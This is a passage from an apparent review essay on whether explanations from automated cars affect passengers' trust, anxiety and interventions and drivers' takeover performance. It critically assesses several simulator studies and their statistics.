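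That can be reconciled with the Stanford students' preference for reasons, because "Obstacle ahead", the Stanford "why" message, also names something the car has perceived. Both results are consistent with people wanting evidence that the car has noticed what is in front of it. Kim and colleagues also suggest using an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, especially for passengers who feel overwhelmed.

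Some evidence also favours more detailed explanations. *The Impact of Explanation Detail in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023) describes a study in which people watched three driving scenes, each in two versions with more or less detailed explanations. The more detailed versions generally gave them a better experience and more confidence in the system. Peintner, Manger and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing transparency and control*, take up the same question for automated vehicles. However, "more detail" can mean very different things, and a passenger might well welcome the reason for a manoeuvre but not the probability of a crash.

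### Reasons and reassurance

Explanations can also be worded to comfort passengers. Jin and colleagues compared factual explanations with ones that added soothing, sympathetic phrases to the same information. They assigned each of 270 people, aged 18 to 70, to one of three scenes: following another vehicle, changing lanes or emergency braking. Each person watched three short videos of that scene, one with a factual explanation, one with a soothing explanation and one with none. The "no explanation" video still showed the car's status or decision, so comparing it with the others tests the effect of adding a reason.

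Both kinds of explanation lowered perceived risk on a five-point scale, by 0.25 points for the factual version and 0.34 for the soothing one, but the difference between them was not significant. Tone did affect mood and trust. Compared with no explanation, factual explanations raised positive feelings by 0.19 points and soothing ones by 0.37. Giving a reason therefore seems to account for most of the drop in perceived risk, and the soothing tone seems mainly to have made the experience more pleasant.

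These effects are small. Based on the published test statistics, style accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in trust and 3 percent of the variation in perceived risk and mood. It had no significant effect on whether people intended to use such a car (p = 0.28) or on their satisfaction with the explanation. The satisfaction result is odd because one of the three videos supposedly had no explanation.

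Jin and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with explanations of emergency braking and lane changes than with explanations of following another vehicle. They take this as a sign that people want more information when the risk is higher. However, the analysis appears to treat each person's three ratings as if they came from three different people. Because each person saw only one scene, this would exaggerate the evidence for differences between scenes. It probably would not exaggerate the effects of style, because everyone saw all three styles and a proper analysis would have compared each person's own ratings.

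The soothing messages contained no more information about the road than the factual ones, so any extra calm they produced was unrelated to how well the car was driving. That may be harmless or even kind for a level 4 passenger, but a level 2 driver would feel reassured without being any better able to judge the car's driving.

### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman and colleagues studied what happens when a car drives well but gives bad explanations. They recruited 232 people in the United States, with an average age of 23.6, many of them students who took part for course credit. The team made 10- to 30-second videos of a simulated car handling situations such as a pedestrian in the road, a flat tyre or a driver running a red light. Text on the dashboard and a synthesized voice explained each action as it happened.

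Each participant saw nine scenarios three times, with identical driving but different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version got the reason wrong by mentioning a cyclist. A third got both the action and the reason wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." The researchers later dropped three of their 27 scenarios because the car made driving errors in them, such as exceeding the speed limit.

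After each video, participants rated their comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving, all from 0 to 10. They also chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control themselves.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
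| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the columns is statistically significant. Judging by the reported standard errors, comfort fell by roughly 0.4 standard deviations when the reason was wrong and by about 0.75 when both parts of the explanation were wrong. Even with accurate explanations, participants chose to take control nearly two thirds of the time.

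The fall in confidence surprised the researchers because the driving never changed. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) had reported a similar pattern, in which people with a poor opinion of a car's display also judged the car's abilities to be worse. Losing confidence can be reasonable, though. If the system that steers also produces the explanations, a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have a real problem with its perception, and the next error could affect the driving. If a separate program writes the explanations, an error may not indicate a problem with the steering. A passenger usually can't tell which kind of system the car has.

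Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could use separate indicators for the driving and explanation systems, so passengers would know the car can still drive when its explanations fail. They acknowledge that this could mislead people if the systems are connected.

The content of an error mattered too. Some false descriptions announced actions that would have caused a crash, while others announced only a wrong turn. The dangerous ones lowered confidence in the driving by a further 0.45 points and satisfaction by a further 0.46. Comfort fell by a further 0.38, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The choice to take control did not change significantly, perhaps because so few people were still willing to rely on the car.

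The driving situation also affected the ratings, regardless of the explanation. Participants rated each scenario's risk of harm and its difficulty from 0 to 10. With difficulty held constant, each extra point of harm lowered comfort by 0.43 points and the share of people willing to rely on the car by about 7 percentage points. Each extra point of difficulty raised that share by about 6 percentage points but had no significant effect on comfort. The researchers suggest that people rely on the car more in difficult situations because they doubt their own ability. However, the harmful scenarios were mostly also the difficult ones (a correlation of 0.69), so the estimates of their separate effects depend on the few scenarios where the two ratings diverged.

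A wrong reason reduced comfort less in more harmful scenarios and more in difficult ones. The same pattern did not appear when both the action and the reason were wrong, although it should have been even stronger there if comfort in dangerous situations was already too low to fall much further. The researchers propose that a completely wrong explanation overrides everything else, while a partly wrong one leaves room for the situation to matter. That is a reasonable guess, but they made it after seeing the results.

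Participants' general trust in automated vehicles did not fall over the session, even though two thirds of the explanations they received were wrong. The only change they reported was that they understood less well why such vehicles make their decisions. An error can therefore make someone want to take control in one situation without lowering their general trust, at least within a single session.

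The experiment probably exaggerates how much errors matter on an ordinary ride. Participants saw the same drive three times with different explanations, which made the errors easy to notice, whereas a passenger who glances up from a phone might miss them. The choice to "take control" was also only a stated preference. Because no car drove without explanations, the results can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Kaufman and colleagues nonetheless advise carmakers to use explanations only if confident they are accurate, and otherwise perhaps to leave them out.

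### When the car should speak at all

Even accurate explanations can be a nuisance. *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, September 2026) compared a car that announced every event immediately with one that spoke selectively. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 rode as passengers in a simulated fully automated car, wearing virtual-reality headsets that let them see their own phones. At different times they watched the road, did a counting task with regular breaks on the phone, or watched a video without breaks. The selective car followed a fixed plan for six kinds of event, under which it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or said nothing.

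The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, with the car that always spoke at once first and the selective car second.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car | Appropriate | Useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Waited | 4.17 / 5.20 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
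| Blocked drop-off point | Video | Waited | 4.05 / 5.00 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 4.71 / 2.39 |

Overall, people found the selective car much less interruptive (2.14 against 3.71, an effect of about one standard deviation) and somewhat more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50), but less useful (3.71 against 4.51). Delaying messages seems to have been the better compromise, since people found it more appropriate and not significantly less useful. Silence also reduced interruptions, but passengers found the announcement of a pedestrian far more useful than silence, although they could see the pedestrian for themselves.

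People can apparently find a car less annoying without trusting it more. Average trust was almost identical for the two cars (4.95 and 4.96). These ratings measured trust in the car's decisions about when to speak, but a separate questionnaire about the whole system also showed no significant difference.

Hamid and colleagues did not ask about comfort or anxiety, and their closest evidence is ambiguous. While passengers were watching the road, their pupils widened more if the car stayed silent. As the pedestrian crossed, pupils widened by an average of 0.16 mm in silence and narrowed by 0.06 mm with the announcement. The researchers conclude that passengers kept responding to the road without narration. But pupils widen with both mental effort and alarm, so the silent car may have made people more attentive, more worried, or both.

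Passengers who trusted automated vehicles before the experiment thought much better of the selective car than those who did not (a correlation of 0.79 for appropriateness and 0.72 for trust). Several passengers wanted the announcement as proof that the car had noticed the event. One of them said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Another passenger, however, didn't need to hear about things that were obvious through the windscreen. As a compromise, some participants suggested that the car briefly acknowledge important events at once and save the details for later, but the experiment did not test this.

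## Do explanations reduce interventions that the car did not ask for?

Two simulator experiments come close to answering this question, but neither can show whether people intervene less with explanations than without them. In the first, a master's thesis from Delft, participants could intervene, but the software counted their interventions only on a ride with explanations. In the second, from Oxford, participants heard different kinds of explanation but could not take control.

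### Experiments that count interventions

A direct test must compare rides with and without explanations, give participants working controls that they believe they may use, and record every use. Du and colleagues compared explanations with silence, but they had told participants that taking over was unnecessary, and nobody took over. Kaufman and colleagues asked people whether they would rather take control, which measures preference rather than behavior.

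Researchers who count unprompted takeovers have often varied something other than explanations. In *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024), 48 people drove a simulator manually and then with automation that followed the vehicle ahead either conservatively or aggressively. They could switch the automation on or off at any time with a button on the steering wheel. The researchers recorded 19 takeovers with the conservative setting and 15 with the aggressive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

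*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people and separated those the car requested from voluntary ones. Drivers who had handled such transitions before and were familiar with automated vehicles were less likely to take over unsafely. Doing other tasks during the automated drive made voluntary takeovers more mentally demanding. That is a reason to reduce unnecessary takeovers, but it doesn't show whether explanations would reduce them.

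### The Delft experiment

*Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025) tested 36 people in a simulated level 5 car. Eighteen heard the car's explanations and 18 read them. Most participants were 26 or younger. They sat in an office chair with a virtual-reality headset and could influence the car with two keys on an ordinary keyboard. They could press "inform" to ask the car to be more careful or "intervene" to override its decision. Each effect lasted seven seconds.

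| Situation | "Inform" | "Intervene" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An obstacle blocks the road | Car slows sooner than planned | Car ignores the obstacle and drives on |
| The road is partly blocked and the car is slowing | Car slows further | Car stops, then resumes |
| Normal driving | Car slows briefly | Car stops, then resumes |

Everyone took the same three rides in the same order. The first lasted five minutes and had neither buttons nor explanations. The second also lasted five minutes and added the buttons. Avgousti told participants to press them as much as they could, so that they would learn what the buttons did. The third lasted ten minutes and added explanations such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead." This time, Avgousti told participants to press the buttons only when they thought it necessary.

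The software logged presses only on the third ride, so Avgousti could compare voice explanations with text ones, but could not compare either with no explanation. A log of the second ride would not have helped much, because people would have pressed more on that ride due to their instructions, and it was half as long, with two staged events instead of five.

Avgousti expected the voice group to trust the car more and press the buttons less. On a seven-point scale, the voice group's trust was 0.25 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.88 (p = 0.47). The voice group also pressed the buttons 1.06 more times on average, with an interval from −2.06 to 4.17 (p = 0.52). Participants averaged about seven presses each, so the data are compatible with voice cutting presses by nearly a third or raising them by more than half. Avgousti suggests that 64 participants would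 have been better, but an experiment would need more than 300 people in each group to detect a difference as small as the observed one (d = 0.22) with 80 percent power.

The most useful evidence is a ranking in which 32 of the 36 participants chose the ride with both buttons and explanations as the least uncomfortable. Participants were more divided on buttons alone, and 12 preferred having no buttons at all. One of them found control without explanations stressful "because I feel like I HAVE to intervene". Another participant wrote that the explanations made it clear when to intervene and when not to. Explanations may therefore relieve the pressure to intervene that the buttons create. The ranking can't prove this, because the ride with explanations always came last, when participants had had the most practice.

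### Liking the buttons and pressing them less

In Avgousti's study, two people read the participants' written comments and classed 17 participants as positive about the buttons and 19 as mixed, neutral or negative. The positive group trusted the car more (5.03 against 4.35, p = 0.047) and pressed the buttons less often (6.18 times against 8.52, p = 0.18). From this, Avgousti draws the main conclusion that offering controls increases trust and may reduce needless interventions.

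That doesn't follow, because everybody had the same buttons. The comparison is between people with different opinions of the buttons, and those people already differed before the ride. Participants who said beforehand that they were comfortable relying on automation trusted the car more (a correlation of 0.48) and pressed less (−0.35). Someone like this might well approve of the buttons, trust the car and leave it alone, without the buttons causing any of it. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who pressed often and found the two keys confusing would have more reason to complain about them afterwards. To measure the effect of having buttons, Avgousti would have needed trust ratings after the ride without them, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire only after the third ride.

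The same problem affects the comparison of people who liked the explanations with people who didn't. The 26 who liked them pressed 6.46 times on average and the other ten pressed 8.5 times, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The trust figures for these groups also contain an error. The thesis reports a gap of 0.68 standard deviations, but the published averages and standard deviations imply a gap of about 1.2.

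Trust scores were a poor predictor of how often participants pressed to intervene. The correlation was about −0.28 in both groups and not significant, so trust accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in presses. An explanation could therefore raise trust modestly and leave the number of interventions almost unchanged.

### Were the interventions unneeded?

Avgousti reasons that a level 5 car can handle everything, so the main remaining danger is a user who interferes. This concern is partly fair, because the "intervene" key could send the car towards an obstacle it was about to stop for. One participant reported using the buttons once and killing a cyclist. Avgousti counts an intervention as unnecessary if it departs from the car's plan without preventing a collision.

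Unlike a level 5 car, the simulated car ignored traffic lights and speed limits, had no turn signals and sometimes wobbled at high speed. Participants knew that it ignored lights and limits, yet one still hesitated over whether to stop it at a red light, and wrote that they wouldn't have pressed the button if the car had stopped by itself. On a real street, someone would need to intervene if a car was about to run a red light.

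The definition also leaves out everything short of a crash. Avgousti acknowledges this and describes people who intervened when the car passed a stopped van with little room to spare. They prevented no collision, but they may have been right to want more space. Avgousti suggests letting passengers choose a driving style, as drivers already do with the following distance for cruise control. That would remove the reason for the intervention, whereas an explanation such as "Road slightly blocked, slowing down" would at best persuade the passenger to tolerate the close pass.

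The count is even harder to interpret because it combines presses of both buttons, so a request to slow down a little counts the same as an order to ignore an obstacle. Fewer orders to ignore obstacles would clearly be good, but fewer requests to slow down might only mean that people were tolerating a car they found too fast.

### The Oxford experiment

In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) asked whether passengers are better off with vague explanations that hide a car's mistakes. Thirty-nine people aged 18 to 59 wore virtual-reality headsets and rode in a simulated level 4 car that announced what it saw and why it acted.

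The explanations came from a decision tree, a model that reaches a prediction through a series of simple tests. The researchers had trained it on annotated driving data to predict a car's next action from its surroundings. When the prediction matched what the simulated car did, the software scored how much each feature along the prediction's path through the tree had contributed. It put the features that scored above a threshold into a template, which gave sentences like "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." When the prediction was wrong, the software used fixed rules to build the sentence from the simulator's record of the scene. The researchers then edited the wording and timing of the explanations.

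The researchers prepared three rides. On the vague ride, the car called every moving vehicle, including a bicycle, a "vehicle", called pedestrians "road users", and called a traffic light a "traffic sign" without giving its colour. On the other two, it named things specifically, so passengers could hear its mistakes. On one of these rides, the car gave one wrong message out of 22, calling another car a van. The researchers based that error rate, about 5 percent, on published tests of real recognition systems. On the other specific ride, 12 of 24 messages had errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist or describing a green light as switched off. Only the messages were wrong. The car obeyed the rules of the road and avoided collisions on every ride.

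After each ride, participants rated their perceived safety, their anxiety and their desire to take control of the car on a scale from 1 to 7. During the ride, they could also press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, but pressing it did not affect the car. The table shows the averages.

| | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
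| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People were significantly more anxious on the ride where half the explanations were wrong than on either of the others (p = 0.003 and 0.01), and they also pressed the button significantly more often. Vague explanations were no better than specific ones that were nearly always right. People felt about equally safe on those two rides, and several complained that they couldn't understand the vague messages.

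The results on the wish to take over are less clear. The wish rose from ride to ride, but Omeiza and colleagues report a significant difference only between the vague ride and the half-wrong one (p = 0.017). They found none between the two specific rides, which had error rates of 5 and 50 percent (p = 0.61), and they conclude that the data don't support their prediction that errors would increase the wish to take over. The written comments do give the prediction some support, since seven people mentioned wanting to take over after the half-wrong ride and only two after each of the others.

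Even the significant result is doubtful. The paper states that its p-values are corrected for three comparisons, which multiplies each by three. But the two p-values for the wish to take over match the uncorrected values calculated from the published average ranks. With the correction, 0.017 would become 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. Each type of explanation also had its own route, and the ride with vague explanations lasted 330 seconds, compared with 256 and 274 for the others, so some of the differences may come from what happened on the road.

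### Two papers, one experiment

An earlier paper, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), reports a significantly stronger wish to take over on the specific ride than on the vague one (p = 0.037). This result almost certainly comes from the same experiment, with the half-wrong ride left out, rather than from an independent one. Both papers have 39 participants, with the same numbers of men, women, licensed drivers and people who had used virtual reality for driving before. The ride lengths, averages and standard deviations are also identical.

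The 2023 paper gives average ranks for perceived safety of 2.15 and 2.22, which are possible only if each person rated three rides. The statistical test ranks each person's rides against one another, so with two rides the average ranks would have to add up to 3, but these add up to 4.37. The 2025 paper reports the same two ranks.

These therefore count as one study. The p-value of 0.037 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a test that compared two of the three rides and ignored the third. The average ranks in the full experiment imply a p-value of about 0.06 for the same pair before correction and about 0.19 after.

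Neither paper measures interventions. Omeiza and colleagues told participants that they could not take over, so the ratings show only how much participants wanted to. These ratings correlated only weakly with use of the discomfort button (0.15, compared with 0.31 for anxiety), so passengers can apparently feel uneasy without wanting to take over, and vice versa.

The researchers also did not include a ride without explanations. In the 2023 paper, they justify this by citing earlier evidence that explanations have positive effects, even placebo explanations with no useful information. In the 2025 paper, they list it as a limitation. Without that ride, we can't tell whether specific explanations made people want control more or vague ones made them want it less.

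### The transparency paradox

Omeiza and colleagues use "transparency paradox" to mean that detail which helps engineers and remote operators may not help passengers, because it reveals harmless mistakes. An engineer who learns that the car mistook a van for a bus can improve its software, but a passenger can only worry. This is a good argument for vague explanations only if the passenger is wrong to worry.

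The passengers had some reason to react. Suppose a passenger doesn't know whether the car gets 5 percent or 50 percent of its messages wrong. A wrong message is ten times as likely from the worse car, so two in a row multiply the odds that this is the worse car by 100. One wrong message among 22 is strong evidence for the better car, because each of the 21 correct messages is nearly twice as likely from that car. A passenger who reasoned this way would be alarmed by the ride where half the messages were wrong, but not by the other specific ride.

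Anxiety followed that pattern closely. It was almost the same on the vague ride and the mostly correct specific ride, and more than a point higher on the half-wrong ride. The wish to take over did not follow the pattern. If we take the averages at face value, it rose by 0.52 points when the messages became specific and by another 0.56 when half of them became wrong. The van was in only one of the 22 messages, so it is unlikely to explain the first rise.

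Omeiza and colleagues offer a better explanation in the 2023 paper. Details help passengers predict and judge what the car is doing, and some then find that they would have driven differently, as one participant said directly. These passengers resemble the German commuters who intervened mostly out of personal preference. A good explanation could therefore increase interventions by giving people something specific to disagree with.

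The second rise is easier to defend. The researchers had made sure the errors were harmless, so no takeover would have been needed, but passengers could not have known that. One passenger wanted control at traffic lights in particular, believing that a person could tell better than this car whether a light was working. That reasoning is sound, because a car that cannot recognise a green light may not recognise a red one either. Omeiza and colleagues note that confusing a bicycle with a motorcycle could lead to poor decisions in more complicated traffic.

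The wish to take over was undesirable in this simulated car, but it was a reasonable response to what the passengers had heard. Vague messages would keep passengers just as calm if the car's perception really were failing, which would be dangerous for a level 2 driver, who has to catch such failures. A level 4 passenger with no controls can't prevent anything by worrying, so the case for vague messages is stronger there, provided that the errors are still reported to a remote operator who can act on them. Even then, designers have little reason, based on this experiment, to choose vague messages over specific ones that are nearly always right, since passengers felt no safer with the vague ones.

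### Helping without taking over

Some takeovers happen only because the driver has no smaller way to help the car. In cooperative control, the driver contributes a decision or a piece of information while the car keeps driving. In *Cooperative Overtaking*, Walch, Woide and colleagues studied a car stuck behind a slower one that blocks its sensors' view of oncoming traffic. The car asks the driver to use a touchscreen to approve overtaking, instead of handing over the wheel. In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen, Figalová and Baumann tested a similar arrangement with 27 people in a simulator and added a "sneak peek" function. It lets the driver shift the car sideways, which could help them see past whatever is in front.

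In both cases the car asks for help, so this cooperation mainly replaces requested takeovers. Avgousti's "inform" button comes closer to replacing unprompted ones, because passengers can use it whenever they like and the car stays in control. Cooperation also has drawbacks. Du's passengers trusted the car that asked for permission less than the one that only announced its plans. And the car asks for approval to overtake because its sensors can't see, so a driver who approves without looking removes the only check on the manoeuvre.

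Some level 2 cars on the road already have a form of cooperative control. A team that included Montgomery, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with level 2 systems about how well they understood the systems. At the time, lane-centring stayed on in Ford and Nissan cars when the driver steered within the lane, but switched off in Tesla and General Motors cars. A driver who nudged the wheel to avoid a pothole would therefore keep the assistance in a Ford but end it in a Tesla, where a researcher might record a takeover.

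A carmaker can therefore reduce takeovers without changing how drivers judge the road or how much they trust the car. This has an advantage over reassuring drivers, because they remain free to act on a doubt. It also means researchers comparing takeovers between cars should count steering and braking inputs as well as the moments when the automation switches off.

### Planning the route around trust

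In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) reduced takeovers by changing the order in which drivers met difficult situations. They first ran an online study in which 100 people each watched nine clips of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. For each clip, participants decided whether to take over, watched the result and rated their trust. Trust tended to rise after participants let the car handle the situation, and to stay level or fall after they took over.

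From these answers, the team built a model of when people take over:

Probability of leaving the car in control = S(b × value of success + (1 − b) × value of failure)

Here b is the driver's belief that the car will cope, which increases with trust, and S is a curve that turns any number into a probability, with S(0) equal to one half. For a pedestrian, the researchers set the value of success at 3 and the value of failure at −9. Under the model, a driver who is 90 percent sure that the car will cope leaves it in control 86 percent of the time. This falls to 50 percent for a driver who is 75 percent sure, and to 5 percent for one who is 50 percent sure. The model fitted the online answers considerably better than one that ignored trust.

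The researchers then used a planning method that estimates the driver's trust, which the car can't observe directly, and chooses the route with the highest expected score. The score rewarded the car for handling incidents itself and gave nothing for manual driving. When the model included trust, the planner picked a route with the truck first, then an empty stretch, the obstacle and finally the pedestrian. When the model left trust out, the planner picked a route with the same kinds of incident in the opposite order, starting with the pedestrian and ending with the truck.

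Twenty-two people, with an average age of 23.7, tried the routes in a moving simulator, 11 on each. They could take over at any time by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel. People on the trust-based route took over less often and mostly gave more favourable answers afterwards. Their scores were significantly higher (p < 0.01), but because the car never failed, a higher score only meant fewer takeovers, weighted by the type of incident. The test statistic corresponds to a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large and probably an overestimate, given only 11 people per route.

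The model clearly overestimated takeovers for the truck. With the values the researchers chose, it can't predict a takeover rate below 27 percent, however much the driver trusts the car, but none of the 22 participants took over. This doesn't refute the general idea that trust affects takeovers, but it does make the model's exact probabilities unreliable.

Each time the car approached an incident, it sounded an alarm and displayed the incident's type. Both groups of drivers got this form of explanation, but they differed in what they had experienced. This suggests that watching a car handle incidents for a few minutes can change how often people intervene, even when the car's messages stay the same.

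It also shows how fewer takeovers could be harmful. Sheng and colleagues assumed that the car could handle every incident, so every takeover they prevented was unnecessary. But a car that steers well past trucks may still be poor at detecting pedestrians. A driver who had met the truck first would trust the car more on reaching the pedestrian, without having any better evidence about the danger ahead. In signal detection terms, the planner shifts the driver's criterion for taking over without improving sensitivity, the driver's ability to tell when a takeover is needed.

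### What a carmaker could claim

This evidence supports the claims that people given override buttons prefer to have explanations with them, and that explanations full of mistakes make passengers anxious. It does not show whether explanations prevent unneeded interventions or make people passive. The same experiments would be needed to test both effects.

The missing comparison would be fairly easy to make. Avgousti's car could drive two equally difficult routes, one with explanations and one without, in an order that varied from person to person. Judging by the spread of presses in the thesis, two separate groups of about 85 people each would be enough to detect a drop of two presses per ride with 80 percent power. If everyone took both rides, and their press counts on the two rides correlated at 0.5, about 44 people would be enough. The software would need to log "inform" and "intervene"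 separately, and the car would have to stop at red lights.

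## Do explanations help when the car asks the driver to take over?

Nobody has clearly shown that explanations make drivers take over faster when the car asks them to, and a long explanation during a takeover may slow them down. The evidence is stronger for benefits afterwards, such as smoother steering and a more accurate idea of what the car can't do. Drivers usually like getting a reason, but their preference poorly predicts how well they will drive.

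### From the alert to steady driving

Suppose the driver of a level 3 car is playing a game on a tablet as the car approaches roadworks it can't handle. When the car issues a takeover request, the driver has to go through several steps, which overlap in practice. An explanation could help or hinder the driver at almost any of them.

| Step | How an explanation could help | How it could delay the driver |
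| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the alert | Shows that the alert is serious | Postpones or drowns out the request |
| Look back at the road | Tells the driver where to look | Draws the eyes to a screen |
| Put hands and feet on the controls | Probably doesn't | Makes the driver wait for the sentence to end |
| Decide what to do | Names the hazard, so the driver needn't search for it | Gives the driver a statement to check |
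| Settle into steady driving | Prepares the driver for what comes next | Competes for attention with steering |

*Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which a few participants waited for a warning sound to end before taking over, and crashed in the simulator as a result.

A full takeover lasts much longer than the average takeover times of one to three seconds might suggest. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites timings of 3 to 4 seconds for drivers to look at the road and 7 to 8 seconds to get their hands and feet in place and press a button to confirm. They first glance at the mirror and instruments after 12 to 15 seconds. According to *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason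 Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), drivers then need another 25 to 30 seconds to regain stable control.

Takeover time covers only the first part of a takeover. Liang and colleagues define it as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. A driver can do either without having checked the mirrors or understood why the car requested the takeover.

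Liang and colleagues also note that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready changes little between situations, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. If so, an explanation could save more time on the decision than on the movement. In one experiment in their review, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. They presumably spent some of that extra second working out what to do, and a message such as "left lane closed" might shorten it.

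### Why speed, quality and liking can diverge

Researchers judge requested takeovers by how fast drivers respond, how well they then drive and how they feel about it. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* similarly separates reaction times, objective quality and subjective quality. There are good reasons to expect these measures to give different results.

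Drivers who have very little time to take over respond quickly but drive worse, which Liang and colleagues attribute to overreaction. With more time, drivers take over later and drive better. Beyond a certain point, extra seconds stop helping, and a driver may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. An explanation that leads a driver to check the next lane before steering would therefore lengthen the takeover time but improve the takeover.

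Measures of quality can mislead too. Smooth steering is a good sign on an open road, but a driver who fails to swerve when necessary also steers smoothly. Crashes are less ambiguous but usually too rare to compare in small experiments.

How much drivers like a message depends on whether they felt hurried or uninformed. They normally rate it after the danger has passed and cannot know whether they would have braked half a second sooner without it, so they can reasonably prefer a message that slowed their reaction.

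### Smoother but no faster

*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) is the clearest example of speed and quality diverging. This dataset comes from a simulator experiment with 64 people that compared a basic interface with an explanatory one in a level 3 car. The drivers had planned and unplanned takeovers, and they rated their trust and perceived safety for the periods before, during and after the task.

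The explanatory interface did not significantly change takeover time in either planned (p = 0.295) or unplanned (p = 0.340) takeovers. But drivers with the interface controlled the car more steadily, with 46 percent less deviation in sideways speed and 58 percent less in steering angle (both p < 0.001). Their trust and perceived safety were also more than 1.4 standard deviations higher in all three periods.

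The result on takeover times doesn't rule out a meaningful delay or improvement. If half of the participants used each interface, as the design suggests, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Takeover times in the experiments that Liang and colleagues list typically have a standard deviation of about a second, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a second, the time a car at 80 km/h takes to travel 11 metres.

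The steering result is more impressive, and it fits the idea that explanations help drivers both decide what to do and do it smoothly. A driver who knows that the left lane is closed can move over once, gently, instead of guessing and then correcting. However, the results come with only a one-paragraph summary, which doesn't give the wording of the messages, the hazards or the number of crashes, so it is unclear whether the smoother drivers were also safer or how the explanations helped them.

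The effect on trust is surprisingly large. The difference of 1.4 standard deviations accounts for about a third of the variation in trust, far more than in the experiments by Jin's and Du's teams, possibly because the basic interface was unusually uninformative. The summary also suggests that the explanations worked partly by calibrating trust, but a rise in trust doesn't show that drivers' trust matched the car's performance any better.

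Other experiments suggest that explanations can slow takeovers. Colley and colleagues cite one by Walch's team in which a takeover request came with or without the alert "Fog". Drivers who got the alert took longer to take over but felt more comfortable. One word takes almost no time to hear or read, so the delay may have come from drivers looking for the fog or feeling less need to hurry.

Wang (2024), in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, found a similar conflict between how quickly drivers responded and what they liked. In a simulator, 39 people tried three versions of a talking assistant that adapted to whether the driver or the car was in control. They preferred more information, but may have braked or steered more slowly in response to hazards when they got it. Wang's technical abstract says only that response time "might be degraded",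 while the abstract for general readers says responses slowed down. The more cautious version seems safer to rely on. Some of these responses may also have come during manual driving, in which case they weren't takeovers.

Drivers sometimes prefer the assistants they drive better with. In an earlier experiment with 24 people, Wang found that conversational assistants were more popular than those using the alternative style of speech, and were associated with better driving. But assistants in the form of a robot were more visually distracting. How an explanation is delivered can therefore matter as well as its content.

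### Before the alert or after it

Wiehr and colleagues tested whether drivers would rather hear the reason before the request or during it. Twenty-three people aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove them towards a construction zone. A beep 15 seconds before the zone signalled them to take over. On one of the four drives, the car also announced, 15 seconds before the beep, that a request was coming. On another, it made this announcement and described the danger at the same point. On a third, it described the danger immediately after the beep.

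The table shows how participants ranked the four versions, with 1 the best, and how hurried they felt on a 20-point scale.

| Version | Average rank | Time pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Advance notice, then beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Advance notice with explanation, then beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Thirteen people ranked the advance notice with an explanation first, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. Most of the benefit came from the advance notice. Adding an explanation to the notice made no significant difference to the ranking (p = 0.65), and neither did adding one after the beep, once the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons.

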